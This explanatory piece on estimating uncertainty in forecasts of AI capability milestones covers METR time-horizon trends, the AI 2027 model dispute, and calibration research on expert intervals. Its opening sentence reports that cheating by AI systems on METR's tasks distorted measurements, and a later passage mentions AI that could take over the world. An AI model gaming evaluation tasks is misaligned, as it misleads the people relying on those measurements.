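Cheating distorted the measurements so much partly because few long tasks were available. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours, METR's limit for reliable measurement. In February, METR (2026) had already described the task set as nearly saturated, meaning the best systems could do almost all of it.

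Nguyen and Fithian describe METR's series of time horizons as ending with Claude Mythos in May 2026. The factor of two describes the error in that older set, so a forecaster who starts from the newer November measurements should take the error from those measurements' own intervals.

### The data component of the example

The example needs a standard deviation for the logarithm of the waiting time. Part of it comes from error in the level of the trend and the rest from error in its slope.

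For the level, take METR's factor of two as a 95% range. A true starting horizon of 6 hours raises the logarithm of the waiting time by 0.13, as shown earlier. If it is 24 hours, the milestone is 6.38 doublings away instead of 7.38 and the logarithm falls by 0.15. The average step is 0.14. The central 95% of a normal curve extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the middle, so

level: 0.14 / 1.96 = 0.07

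For the slope, METR's interval of 107 to 161 days translates directly, because the waiting time is proportional to the doubling time:

slope: (ln 161 − ln 107) / (2 × 1.96) = 0.409 / 3.92 = 0.10

If the two errors are independent, their squares add:

data error: √(0.07² + 0.10²) = 0.12

To turn this into a 90% range, the forecaster multiplies and divides the 967 days by exp(1.645 × 0.12) = 1.22, which gives 794 to 1,178 days, or April 2028 to April 2029. She would give this range if she were certain that the trend would continue and that her judgement was sound.

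The estimate is narrow partly because it uses a factor of two. That figure is typical, but the intervals for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are wider, especially on the high side. The example uses two because earlier systems, which METR measured well within the range of its tasks, also limit how far off the level can be. A forecaster who doubts this could use a factor of four, which raises the level part to 0.14 and the total to 0.17.

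The other assumption is that the two parts are independent. If METR overestimated the most recent systems, the starting horizon is too high and the fitted line is too steep, and both errors make the date too early. With a correlation of 0.5, the total would be 0.15.

### Data errors that nobody has measured

The 0.12 also leaves out any systematic error in the lengths of the long tasks. METR mostly estimated these lengths, and the bootstrap doesn't test for such an error. In his note on limitations, the METR author credits a colleague with pointing out that a consistent error in these lengths could distort the measured acceleration of 2025.

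One way to judge such an error is to drop the doubtful data and see how far the answer moves. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* does this for METR's 2025 paper, which took most of its longer tasks from the HCAST collection. The contributor distrusted METR's estimated task lengths, partly because METR had listed the easy version of the contributor's own task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Contributors and the people who tried out their tasks also had an incentive to exaggerate, since they earned more if a task took longer.

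But dropping every task whose length was estimated barely changed the forecast date of a one-month horizon. The contributor tentatively suggests that either METR had adjusted its estimates well, or most of these tasks were so hard that no AI system completed them, so their exact lengths hardly mattered. The second explanation is weaker now that the best systems complete many long tasks.

Dropping data can also mislead if too little remains. When the contributor kept only the HCAST tasks that METR had never made public, the date moved to mid-2039. One of the paper's authors replied that keeping 32 of 170 tasks makes the error √(170 / 32) = 2.3 times as large. The filter had also removed all the tasks easy enough for systems before GPT-4, which cut the series to a third of its length and tripled the error in the slope. Together, the two effects make the error about 6.9 times as large. The author's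 own run on the restricted data, using the 2024–2025 trend, gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to mid-2047. After the contributor put METR's shortest tasks back, the date for the full series was only about half a year later than the original.

Where a refit isn't possible, the forecaster can set a range for the error itself and calculate what it does to the date. Suppose METR has the short tasks right but lists the long ones at twice their true length. GPT-4, near the start of the 2023 trend, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. From there to 12 hours is 7.5 doublings, but to a true 6 hours it is only 6.5. The same progress then took fewer doublings, so the doubling time is roughly 151 days instead of 131. The milestone is also one doubling further away:

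waiting time = 8.38 × 151 days = 1,265 days

This is 31% longer than the example's 967 days. A factor-of-two error that affected all tasks equally would add only 14%.

A factor of two is probably too pessimistic, because errors in single tasks partly average out and METR's corrections are smaller. Suppose the forecaster is 95% sure that the lengths of the long tasks are off by at most a factor of 1.5 in either direction. By the same calculation, the wait could be up to 17% longer or 15% shorter, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.08. Combining this with the measured errors raises the data component from 0.12 to 0.14.

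If she thinks the error probably runs in one direction, she should move the central date instead of only widening the range. For example, if she accepts a 30% reduction for noisy lengths, she starts from 8.4 hours, which delays the milestone to December 2028 with the doubling time unchanged. The worked example keeps 12 hours and 0.12, which are based only on METR's published figures, so its data component is at the low end of what a forecaster could defend.

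## Judging the error in the forecasting model

To judge model error in the worked example, the forecaster takes the 12-hour starting horizon as exact and asks how far off the date could be because time horizons won't keep doubling every 131 days.

A forecaster can quantify the error in her model by setting a spread around the central trend, so that the wait may be longer or shorter by some factor. She can also assign weights to alternative forecasting models. Neither method covers futures that nobody has modelled, so she can reserve some probability for "none of these".

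### Four curves through the same data

METR's results don't settle which trend to extrapolate. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent analysis from February 2026, tests four trends on them. It treats the tasks like exam questions, giving each AI system an ability score and each task a difficulty. Difficulty rises with how long the task takes a human, but also varies at random between tasks of the same length. Each trend is a curve of ability against release date.

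The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches two time horizons, with 95% credible intervals in brackets.

| Curve | Assumption | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Every doubling takes equally long | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | Doublings get faster | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
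| Power law | Doublings get faster or slower, as the data suggest | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Ability levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

All four curves fit the existing results about equally well, and their scores for predicting results left out of the fit were too close to show which curve was best. A commenter from METR guessed that including systems going back to 2019 would help distinguish the curves. The analyst added them, but the scores stayed close. The analyst also tried a curve that reaches infinity on some date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the prior, which means the data contained almost no information about it.

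The choice of curve matters more for distant milestones. The linear and quadratic curves give dates 10 months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. The example's milestone, a working year, lies between those two horizons.

The analyst's data end before Claude Opus 4.6, so the dates aren't comparable with the example's, but the proportions are still useful. From February 2026, the linear curve takes 31 months to reach a one-month horizon and the quadratic takes 21, about a third less. Shortening the example's 967 days by the same proportion gives 655 days, or November 2027. The analyst warns that all the intervals are too narrow because they treat the human task times as exact.

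The structure of the analysis has an even larger effect at higher success rates. An 80% horizon can mean the task length at which a system has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty, or on a task picked at random. In the reanalysis, the second definition gives horizons about ten times shorter, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. On the linear curve, systems reach a one-month 80% horizon in February 2029 under the first definition and in October 2030 under the second.

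Analysts who agree on the definition can still get very different results. A statistician who does some work with METR also used random tasks and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems, whereas the analyst got about five minutes for one recent system, compared with METR's 42. The statistician suspected that the analyst had overestimated how much difficulty varies by including tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated. The two definitions agree at 50%, which is a good reason to set the example's milestone there.

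### The curve behind each time horizon

METR also has to choose a curve to turn one system's results into a time horizon. Its logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. AI systems occasionally fail those tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower. The shallower curve tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% one.

To show how strong this effect is, METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This strictly improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

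METR then tried eleven alternatives to its usual curve. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. When tested on task families left out of the fit, a logistic curve with the same slope for every system predicted best.

METR estimates that reasonable alternatives would reduce recent 50% horizons by at most 35%. In the example, a 35% reduction would add 0.62 doublings, or 81 days, to the wait. This is only 8% of the wait, so the example doesn't include a separate term for it.

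### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

The example's forecasting model is a single straight line on a logarithmic scale. More elaborate models can include more of the factors that drive AI progress, but they can also be wrong in more ways.

In April 2025, a group of forecasters published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. They also published a simulation of when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do the coding work of an AI company's best engineers, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the simulation extrapolates METR's time horizons at 80% success. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025) examined the simulation's code and assumptions.

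Much of the critique concerns a curve to which the forecasters gave a probability of about 40%. It starts from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is therefore

t(n) = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and t(n) approaches 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon at that point whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds and still got a median date of 2035. titotal also objected that the forecasters gave the 10% no uncertainty, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the simulation.

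Fitting the curve to the data doesn't remove the problem. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one reaches an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each defensible with a plausible story about which data to ignore. Their forecasts for the arrival of the superhuman coder range from less than a year away to ten years away to never.

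titotal also found a mistake by running the simulation backwards. The forecasters had assumed that AI tools already made AI research 1.1 times as fast as it would be without them, and that this multiplier would rise to about 8.5 by the time of the superhuman coder. Run back to 2022, the simulation gave a multiplier of about 0.6, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* traced this to a bug. The code took the geometric mean of the multipliers, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06 halfway to the superhuman coder. The forecasters had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. Correcting the bug delayed the median date by nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few of the group's own, moved the median from August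 2027 to November 2029.

The group nevertheless defends accelerating growth, and now thinks its original 45% was too low. It argues that an AI system far better than humans at every task could complete tasks of any human length, so its time horizon would be infinite, which growth with a constant doubling time would never reach. It also argues that long tasks depend on the same general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so a system that improves at these should improve at many long tasks at once.

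titotal doubts both arguments. An AI system with a thousand-year horizon would already be extremely powerful, so titotal sees no reason to expect horizons to shoot up to infinity. The forecasters' original write-up had itself conceded that the horizon would stay finite if the chance of success kept falling as tasks got longer. On the second argument, titotal suspects that long tasks are harder for AI systems to learn, because there are far fewer examples and tutorials for them than for short ones.

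The group replies to the nanosecond test that the speed of doubling should depend on how capable AI systems are, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also start with a longer doubling time. This is a fair defence of the idea of acceleration, but it doesn't justify the choice of 10%. The group itself calls the form of the curve highly uncertain.

The two sides also disagree about when a forecasting model is good enough to use. titotal wants a model to have strong theory behind it or a good match with past data before anyone bases decisions on it, and recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. AI Futures Project answers that people can't avoid decisions that depend on AI timelines, such as whether to go to law school, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. A forecaster judging model error doesn't have to settle this disagreement, since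 both sides accept that many different curves fit the data.

### What changed in the December 2025 model

The successor to the simulation, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), gives later dates. With every input at the median value chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the accelerating version of the old simulation put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one puts it in December 2031. The group breaks down the five-year delay roughly as follows:

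| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Updated estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Less help from AI tools before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments counted as a separate input | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the delay came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than the old simulation had predicted. Most of the rest came from changes to the forecasting model, such as adding diminishing returns to software research, which the old model had left out.

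The shape of the trend still matters a great deal in the new model. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, replaced accelerating growth with a constant doubling time and kept his other inputs the same. This delayed the model's date for full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030.

The example can borrow the new model's central assumption, which is that each doubling takes 8% less effort than the one before. If effort grows steadily, each doubling also takes 8% less time:

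waiting time = 131 × (1 − 0.92^7.38) / 0.08 = 753 days

If each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, the milestone moves from September 2028 to February 2028. Anyone who adopts this curve must also accept that it reaches an infinite horizon at the end of July 2030. If each doubling instead took 8% longer than the one before, the wait would be 1,252 days and the milestone would arrive in July 2029.

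### Weighting rival forecasting models

If several forecasting models seem plausible, the forecaster can decide how much to trust each one. In a review of forecasts from 2022 and earlier, the research institute Epoch AI did this for five models of when transformative or general AI would arrive. Eight staff members judged how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. Epoch AI scaled the answers to add up to one and averaged them.

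| Forecasting model | Basis | Median date | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Computing power, by comparison with brains and evolution | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | Decades of AI research without success | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | Past changes in the growth of the world economy | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights | Rate of major discoveries in AI | After 3000 | 0.03 |
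| Whole brain emulation | Progress towards simulating a human brain | 2064 | 0.03 |

The probability of AI arriving by a given year is then the weighted sum of the five models' probabilities. The combined median was 2089. These dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the method and the disagreement among the staff are still useful. One person gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83 and another gave them 0.14. Using each person's weights for all five models, the probability of AI arriving by 2050 is about 40% for the first person and 16% for the second.

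Epoch AI combined judgement-based forecasts separately, using a different formula, because the forecasters had presumably already considered all the evidence.

In the example, the forecaster could use METR's doubling times for three different periods as rival models. Suppose she gives a weight of 60% to 131 days and 20% each to 89 and 196 days. On the logarithmic scale, the shorter wait is 0.39 below the central one and the longer wait is 0.40 above it. The standard deviation is therefore

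√(0.2 × 0.39² + 0.2 × 0.40²) = 0.25

The blogger Dynomight prefers to draw many possible curves by hand, which avoids choosing a formula. A forecaster could draw twenty continuations of METR's graph, note when each one reaches 2,000 hours, and leave out the earliest and the latest. The other eighteen would give a 90% range. Hand-drawn curves can stall and restart, which the usual formulas don't allow. But the forecaster can only draw futures that occur to her, and she may draw them too close together.

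### Leaving room for "none of these"

Epoch AI's weights add up to one, so the weighted sum assumes that one of the five models is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that drops this assumption. They were writing about estimates of very unlikely catastrophes, where the chance that the argument is wrong can be far greater than the probability it yields. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

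P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A forecasting model supplies only P(X|A), the probability of the event if the argument holds. The forecaster has to judge the other quantities herself.

Ord and his co-authors divide the ways an argument can fail into errors of theory, model and calculation. The AI 2027 dispute includes possible examples of all three. The bug in the research multiplier was a calculation error. The curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last may be a poor model of how horizons grow. And if long horizons on METR's tasks don't lead to superhuman coding, the underlying theory is wrong. Better measurements of today's AI systems wouldn't fix any of these errors, so all three belong in the component for error in the forecasting model.

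The AI 2027 forecasters allow for such failures in their all-things-considered forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defines these as forecasts of what will happen, after adjusting the output of the group's models. In April 2025, the two versions of the simulation gave Lifland median dates of August 2027 and December 2028 for the superhuman coder. His all-things-considered median was 2030, because the simulation might contain errors or omit something and because other approaches pointed to later dates.

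He made a similar adjustment to the December 2025 model. It gave him a median of late 2030 for full automation of coding, which he moved to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Measured from the end of 2025, these changes lengthened the median wait by about a third and the 90th-percentile wait by about 60%.

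Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the range in both directions. In January 2026, Lifland's all-things-considered median for AI that matches top experts at almost every mental task was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

AI Futures Project explains these adjustments in words, so readers can argue with them. But nobody can yet check their size, because none of the milestones has a settled date. Lifland thinks his 2025 adjustment was in the right direction, though he is judging it against his own later model.

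### The model component of the example

For the spread, the example uses METR's doubling times of 89 and 196 days as the ends of a 90% range around 131 days. With a normal curve on the logarithmic scale, that gives

model error: (ln 196 − ln 89) / (2 × 1.645) = 0.789 / 3.29 = 0.24

This is almost the same as the 0.25 from the weights. It gives a 90% range of 652 to 1,435 days, or November 2027 to January 2030. The range from data error alone was April 2028 to April 2029.

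The 0.24 could be too large, because the 89-day figure comes from only a few systems. Some of the gap between 89 and 131 days is sampling error, which the data component already includes.

There is a stronger case that the example's standard deviation is too small. The quadratic curve fits the data as well as the linear one, but it would put the milestone at about the early end of the range. Corrections to the AI 2027 simulation also stretched its median wait, counted from April 2025, from 28 months to 55. On the logarithmic scale, that is a step of 0.68, nearly three of the example's standard deviations. The example has no research multiplier to get wrong, which partly justifies a narrower spread.

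The example also includes a 15% chance that the trend breaks. If it does, the median wait is ten years from February 2026, with a standard deviation of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale. The 90% range for a broken trend is October 2029 to December 2052.

If 7.38 doublings take ten years, each takes 495 days on average, about two and a half times as long as METR's slowest estimate. A break therefore means a severe slowdown, which could happen if companies run short of chips, energy or money. A return to doubling every 196 days doesn't count as a break, because the spread already covers it.

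The 15% is a judgement, though the forecaster can compare it with other figures. The AI 2027 forecasters originally gave a probability of 10% to doublings that take longer and longer. They also mention a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. One formula consistent with this rule gives a trend that has lasted T years a probability of T / (T + t) of lasting another t. METR's series was about seven years old in February 2026, and the example needs it to last another 2.65 years:

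chance of an earlier end = 1 − 7 / (7 + 2.65) = 27%

This figure includes accelerations and mild slowdowns as well as severe ones, so 15% for a severe slowdown is reasonable.

With the formula from *Probing the Improbable*, the forecaster can see how much the break matters. Let X be the event that no AI system reaches the milestone by the end of 2030. Counting only model error, X has a probability of 0.5% if the trend holds and 88% if it breaks, so

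P(X) = 0.005 × 0.85 + 0.88 × 0.15 = 14%

With a 10% chance of a break, the probability is 9%, and with a 25% chance it is 22%. If the forecaster left out the break and instead widened the spread from 0.24 to 0.30, the probability would be only 2%.

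## Judging the forecaster's own error

For the third component, the script has the forecaster set aside the errors she has already counted and estimate how far off her remaining judgements could be. In the worked example, those judgements include the 15% chance that the trend breaks and the use of METR's fastest and slowest doubling times as the ends of a 90% range. She chose these numbers because they seemed reasonable. She would correct any specific mistake she knew of, so the remaining errors are ones she doesn't know about.

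Physicists have the same problem. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) describes measurements of the mass of the Z boson, a subatomic particle, at the LEP collider. For the first five years, nobody considered that local trains might affect the results. Better monitoring then showed unexpected variations in the collider's magnetic field, which physicists eventually traced to current leaking from electric railway lines. Researchers routinely repeat measurements with different instruments, times and assumptions to catch such errors. But Bailey notes that these checks are unlikely to reveal an error that is smaller than the uncertainty researchers already expect, or one that stays the same when the conditions change.

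Rereading one's own reasoning is a weaker check of this kind. A more basic problem is that if a forecaster tends to give ranges that are too narrow, her range for expert error will probably be too narrow as well. A better guide is how often intervals like hers have missed in the past, though nearly all of that evidence comes from outside AI.

### How often scientists' intervals miss

Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, x₁ ± u₁ and x₂ ± u₂, he divided the difference by the combined uncertainty:

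z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

If the researchers had judged their uncertainties correctly and the errors followed a normal curve, z would be below 2 about 95% of the time.

| Measurements | Pairs with z below 2 | Value of z that 95% of pairs stay below |
|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 84% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 84% | 4.0 |
| Medical research | 82% | 3.5 |
| Constants | 78% | 7.2 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 65% | 9.0 |
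| Normal curve | 95% | 1.96 |

The laboratories agreed least, although they were often measuring parts of the same sample. They were also the only group that didn't know what value to expect. Some of the agreement in the other fields may therefore come from researchers knowing earlier results. AI forecasters read each other's work too, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) examined historical measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants. They found that the reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors, much as people in psychological experiments are persistently overconfident. They also argue that judging the possible systematic error in a measurement is unavoidably subjective, even in physics.

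The last column of the table also shows that large errors can be more common than even a widened normal curve predicts. In particle physics, 84% of differences were below 2. If the errors had followed a normal curve wider than the physicists thought, 95% would have been below 2.8, but the actual 95% cutoff was 3.7. A correction that fixes someone's 80% or 90% intervals may therefore leave their 99% intervals far too narrow.

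### Widening factors for unsuspected errors

One remedy is to multiply every stated uncertainty by a factor taken from past errors. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, estimated such factors by comparing old values with later ones that were at least four times as precise. For example, the electron mass recommended in 1961 was 3.3 of its stated standard deviations from the value accepted in 1990. Across 340 such pairs from particle and nuclear physics, 15% to 30% of the old values were off by more than two stated standard deviations, while a normal distribution predicts 5%.

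He found a similar pattern in about 200 pairs of measurements of uranium in soil near a former uranium plant in Ohio. Such samples are rarely measured twice, but lawyers had asked for a second set of measurements to establish that the data were credible in court.

Shlyakhter explains the large errors by supposing that researchers misjudge their own standard deviations by varying amounts. The true standard deviation is t times the stated one. The factor t is never below 1, and values above 1 become less likely along half of a normal curve whose width is u. When u is zero, everyone states the right uncertainty and the errors follow a normal curve. When u is 1 or more, the probability of an error larger than x stated standard deviations is approximately

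P = exp(−x / (0.7u + 0.6)), for x of 3 or more

The physical measurements fit a u of about 1. Setting P to 5% then gives x = 3.9, or 3.8 without the approximation. A 95% interval should therefore extend 3.8 stated standard deviations either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, which makes it 1.94 times as wide. For a 90% interval, x is 3.0 instead of 1.645, which makes the interval 1.8 times as wide. If a researcher with this u gives ordinary 90% intervals, about two-thirds of them will contain the true value.

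Forecasts did much worse. Shlyakhter examined United Nations projections from the early 1970s of national populations in 1985, and US government projections of energy production and use in 1990. Both sets fit a u of about 3, which implies widening a 90% interval by a factor of about 3.8. Only about 30% of outcomes fell between the low and high projections, according to the fitted curve.

Shlyakhter left the most extreme errors out of this comparison, including those for more than a quarter of the energy sectors, which makes the forecasters look better than they were. But he treated the range between the low and high projections as a 68% interval, although the forecasters had not attached a probability to it. Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from treating scenarios as probability intervals.

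A companion chapter reports that energy projections made in 1987 for 1990 had somewhat smaller errors than those made in 1983 but also narrower ranges, so large misses relative to the stated range were about as common. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) shows the same pattern in measurements of the neutron's lifetime, which became more accurate over the years, although their errors did not shrink relative to the stated uncertainties. An AI forecaster should therefore not assume that her intervals will become better calibrated as the milestone approaches.

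Shlyakhter recommends applying the factor only after a normal analysis and stating it so that readers can undo it. He acknowledges that a default factor does not depend on how good a particular study is. It widens a careful forecaster's range as much as a careless one's, unless each has their own track record.

### Building an interval from past errors

A forecaster who has made the same kind of forecast many times can use her past errors directly instead of the widening factor. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 18 quantities that the US Energy Information Administration projects in its Annual Energy Outlook, such as natural gas prices and electricity sales. Some of the agency's past projections had been wrong by several hundred percent.

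Kaack and colleagues calculated the spread of the agency's errors from 1985 to 2002 for each number of years ahead. They placed a normal curve with that spread around each projection published from 2003 to 2014. For prices, they used the logarithm of the ratio between projected and actual price, the same scale the worked example uses for waiting times. These curves scored better than the agency's own high and low scenarios for all 18 quantities, on a measure that rewards both calibration and sharpness. The scenarios were easy to beat because they scored only slightly better than the central projection alone.

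Kaack and colleagues found that past errors were little guide to the direction of future ones. Lowering new projections because past ones had mostly been too high made the central projection worse for most of the quantities. Coal production and household energy use were the exceptions. A forecaster whose past dates were mostly too late therefore has good reason to widen her interval, but less reason to move its centre.

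Other forecasters use the same method for inflation and for the "cone of uncertainty" around a hurricane's likely track. It works well only if future errors resemble past ones. Kaack and colleagues had about 30 years of projections but still consider their sample very small. They also doubt that the errors were stable, because the agency's methods, the technology and the regulations all changed. Someone forecasting the date of a new AI milestone has no comparable series of past projections.

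### Cooke's seed questions

A forecaster without a track record can create one by answering seed questions, whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon know. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that weights experts by their performance on these questions.

For each seed, the expert gives a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a value it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The analyst compares these expected shares, p, with the actual shares, s, over N seeds:

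statistic = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose a forecaster answers 20 seeds and the truth falls in her four bins 4, 6, 6 and 4 times. Her 90% intervals have held the truth 12 times out of 20, or 60% of the time. The statistic is

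2 × 20 × (2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.45)) = 12.4

and her score is 0.006. With counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1, the statistic would be zero and the score 1.

Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a measure of how narrow the expert's distributions are, and uses the product as the expert's weight in the group's combined forecast. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Calibration varies far more between experts than narrowness does, so it usually has the larger effect on the weights, and an expert can't gain much by giving narrow ranges that miss the true value.

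Few experts do well on this test. In 49 studies since 2006, on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit, only 140 of 530 experts had calibration scores above 0.05. Most studies had one or two such experts, and the best score in a study was generally at least 10,000 times the worst.

Good performance on the seeds matters only if it carries over to the questions the analyst can't yet answer. In the same 49 studies, forecasts weighted by performance tended to be better calibrated than simple averages of all the experts' forecasts, and their lead was clearer when the comparison also counted how narrow the intervals were. But the analysts tested the weighted forecasts on the same seeds they had used to set the weights, which favours the weighting. Setting the weights with some of the seeds and testing the forecasts on the rest would be fairer. Even that would show only that skill carries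 over from one seed to another, and the target question may differ from the seeds more than they differ from each other.

### Seeds for an AI date

A lone forecaster has no one to be weighted against, but she can still use seed questions to measure how often her intervals contain the true answer. The seed questions should require the same kind of judgement as the target. For an AI date, that means extrapolating a trend to estimate when it will pass a given level. She could ask when the best score on an AI benchmark will pass 80%, or when METR will next report a record time horizon. She should answer these questions with the same script and calculation that she uses for the milestone, because otherwise the hit rate would apply to a different method.

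If AI progress speeds up, however, twenty AI seed dates may all arrive early, and the forecaster will learn little more from them than from one or two. The temperature experiments in Pittsburgh and Washington had the same weakness. She can reduce the problem by adding dates from other technologies, such as when the price of batteries or solar panels will fall below a certain level. General-knowledge questions are less useful because they test memory rather than extrapolation.

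Nearly all the seeds will also resolve much sooner than the milestone. The energy projections are somewhat reassuring, because they missed their stated ranges about as often three years ahead as seven years ahead. But nobody has shown that this holds for AI, or for questions that resolve in only a few months.

Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, notes limited evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects such as AI, or to the distant future.

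### The record on AI itself

Hadshar describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other risks. Over four months, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. One question asked when a single AI system would meet four criteria, including passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test (judges try to tell the system apart from a human) and learning the video game Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play.

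| Group | Median date | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | 2035 to 2120 |
| All experts | 2046 | 2029 to 2097 |
| AI experts (nine people) | 2046 | 2029 to 2100 |

Measured from 2022, the superforecasters' interval extends by a factor of roughly three in each direction, and the AI experts' by slightly more. Both groups therefore expressed much more uncertainty than the worked example has included so far, since its range for model error extends by a factor of only 1.5. However, the example's milestone is nearer and more narrowly defined.

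We can't yet calculate a fair hit rate for these intervals. All three begin in 2029 or later, so a system that met the criteria today would count as a miss for each of them, and none can score a hit for several years. The same is true of most long-range AI forecasts. The first to resolve will be those where AI arrived sooner than expected, so anyone who counts only resolved forecasts will conclude that forecasters are too cautious about when AI will arrive.

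Revisions suggest the direction of forecasters' errors, although a revision is not itself an observed error. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average expected wait for artificial general intelligence fell from about 50 years to about five within five years. If the early forecasts had been right, the wait would have fallen by only five years. The 13-year shift in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was also toward earlier dates, and METR's 2025 trend also proved too slow.

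Forecasters who expected AI very soon have instead moved their dates later. The corrections to the AI 2027 simulation delayed its median date by more than two years. Between 2023 and 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecasts later, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who had expected a much longer wait, moved his earlier. AI has mostly improved faster than forecasters with late dates expected but more slowly than those who started with 2027 expected, so the record doesn't support a single correction for every forecaster.

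Some expert error is visible before a forecast resolves. After the tournament, the institute surveyed the participants again. About 26% of superforecasters gave artificial general intelligence at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, meaning by the end of 2072. The gap was wider among the experts, at 36% and 61%. The two extra years can hardly account for these gaps. Better data or a better forecasting model would not remove the inconsistency, because it comes from the forecasters' own answers.

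### Should disagreement widen the interval?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, argued in 2026 that experts' lasting disagreement about when transformative AI will arrive is itself a reason for a wide interval. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. The experts draw on knowledge from different fields that no single person can fully assess. To justify a narrow range, forecasters would have to believe that the well-informed people who disagree with them are almost certainly wrong. Yet when two equally capable people disagree, each should expect the other to be right about half the time.

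Ord adds that individual experts are less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI soon. His median for AI that matches top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks is 2030, but his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away.

One reader objected that Ord's milestone is so vague that people may disagree for years about whether AI has reached it. Some of the spread between experts' dates may then come from different definitions. Ord replied that precise definitions have their own problems. For instance, a forecast of when AI could do 99% of remote jobs may depend on a few jobs that the law reserves for humans and that have little to do with the dangers he cares about.

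Another reader gave a 50% chance of full automation of AI research within five years and said that deferring to other experts would widen the distribution only a bit and move its median later. This reader thinks the arguments for an early date are good, though not clear-cut. This directly challenges Ord's premise, because someone who has examined the arguments and found one side stronger no longer has to treat everyone as equally likely to be right. But people on the other side would describe themselves the same way. In the 2022 tournament, four months of discussion reduced the spread of the superforecasters' median dates by 38% but increased the spread among the AI experts by 35%.

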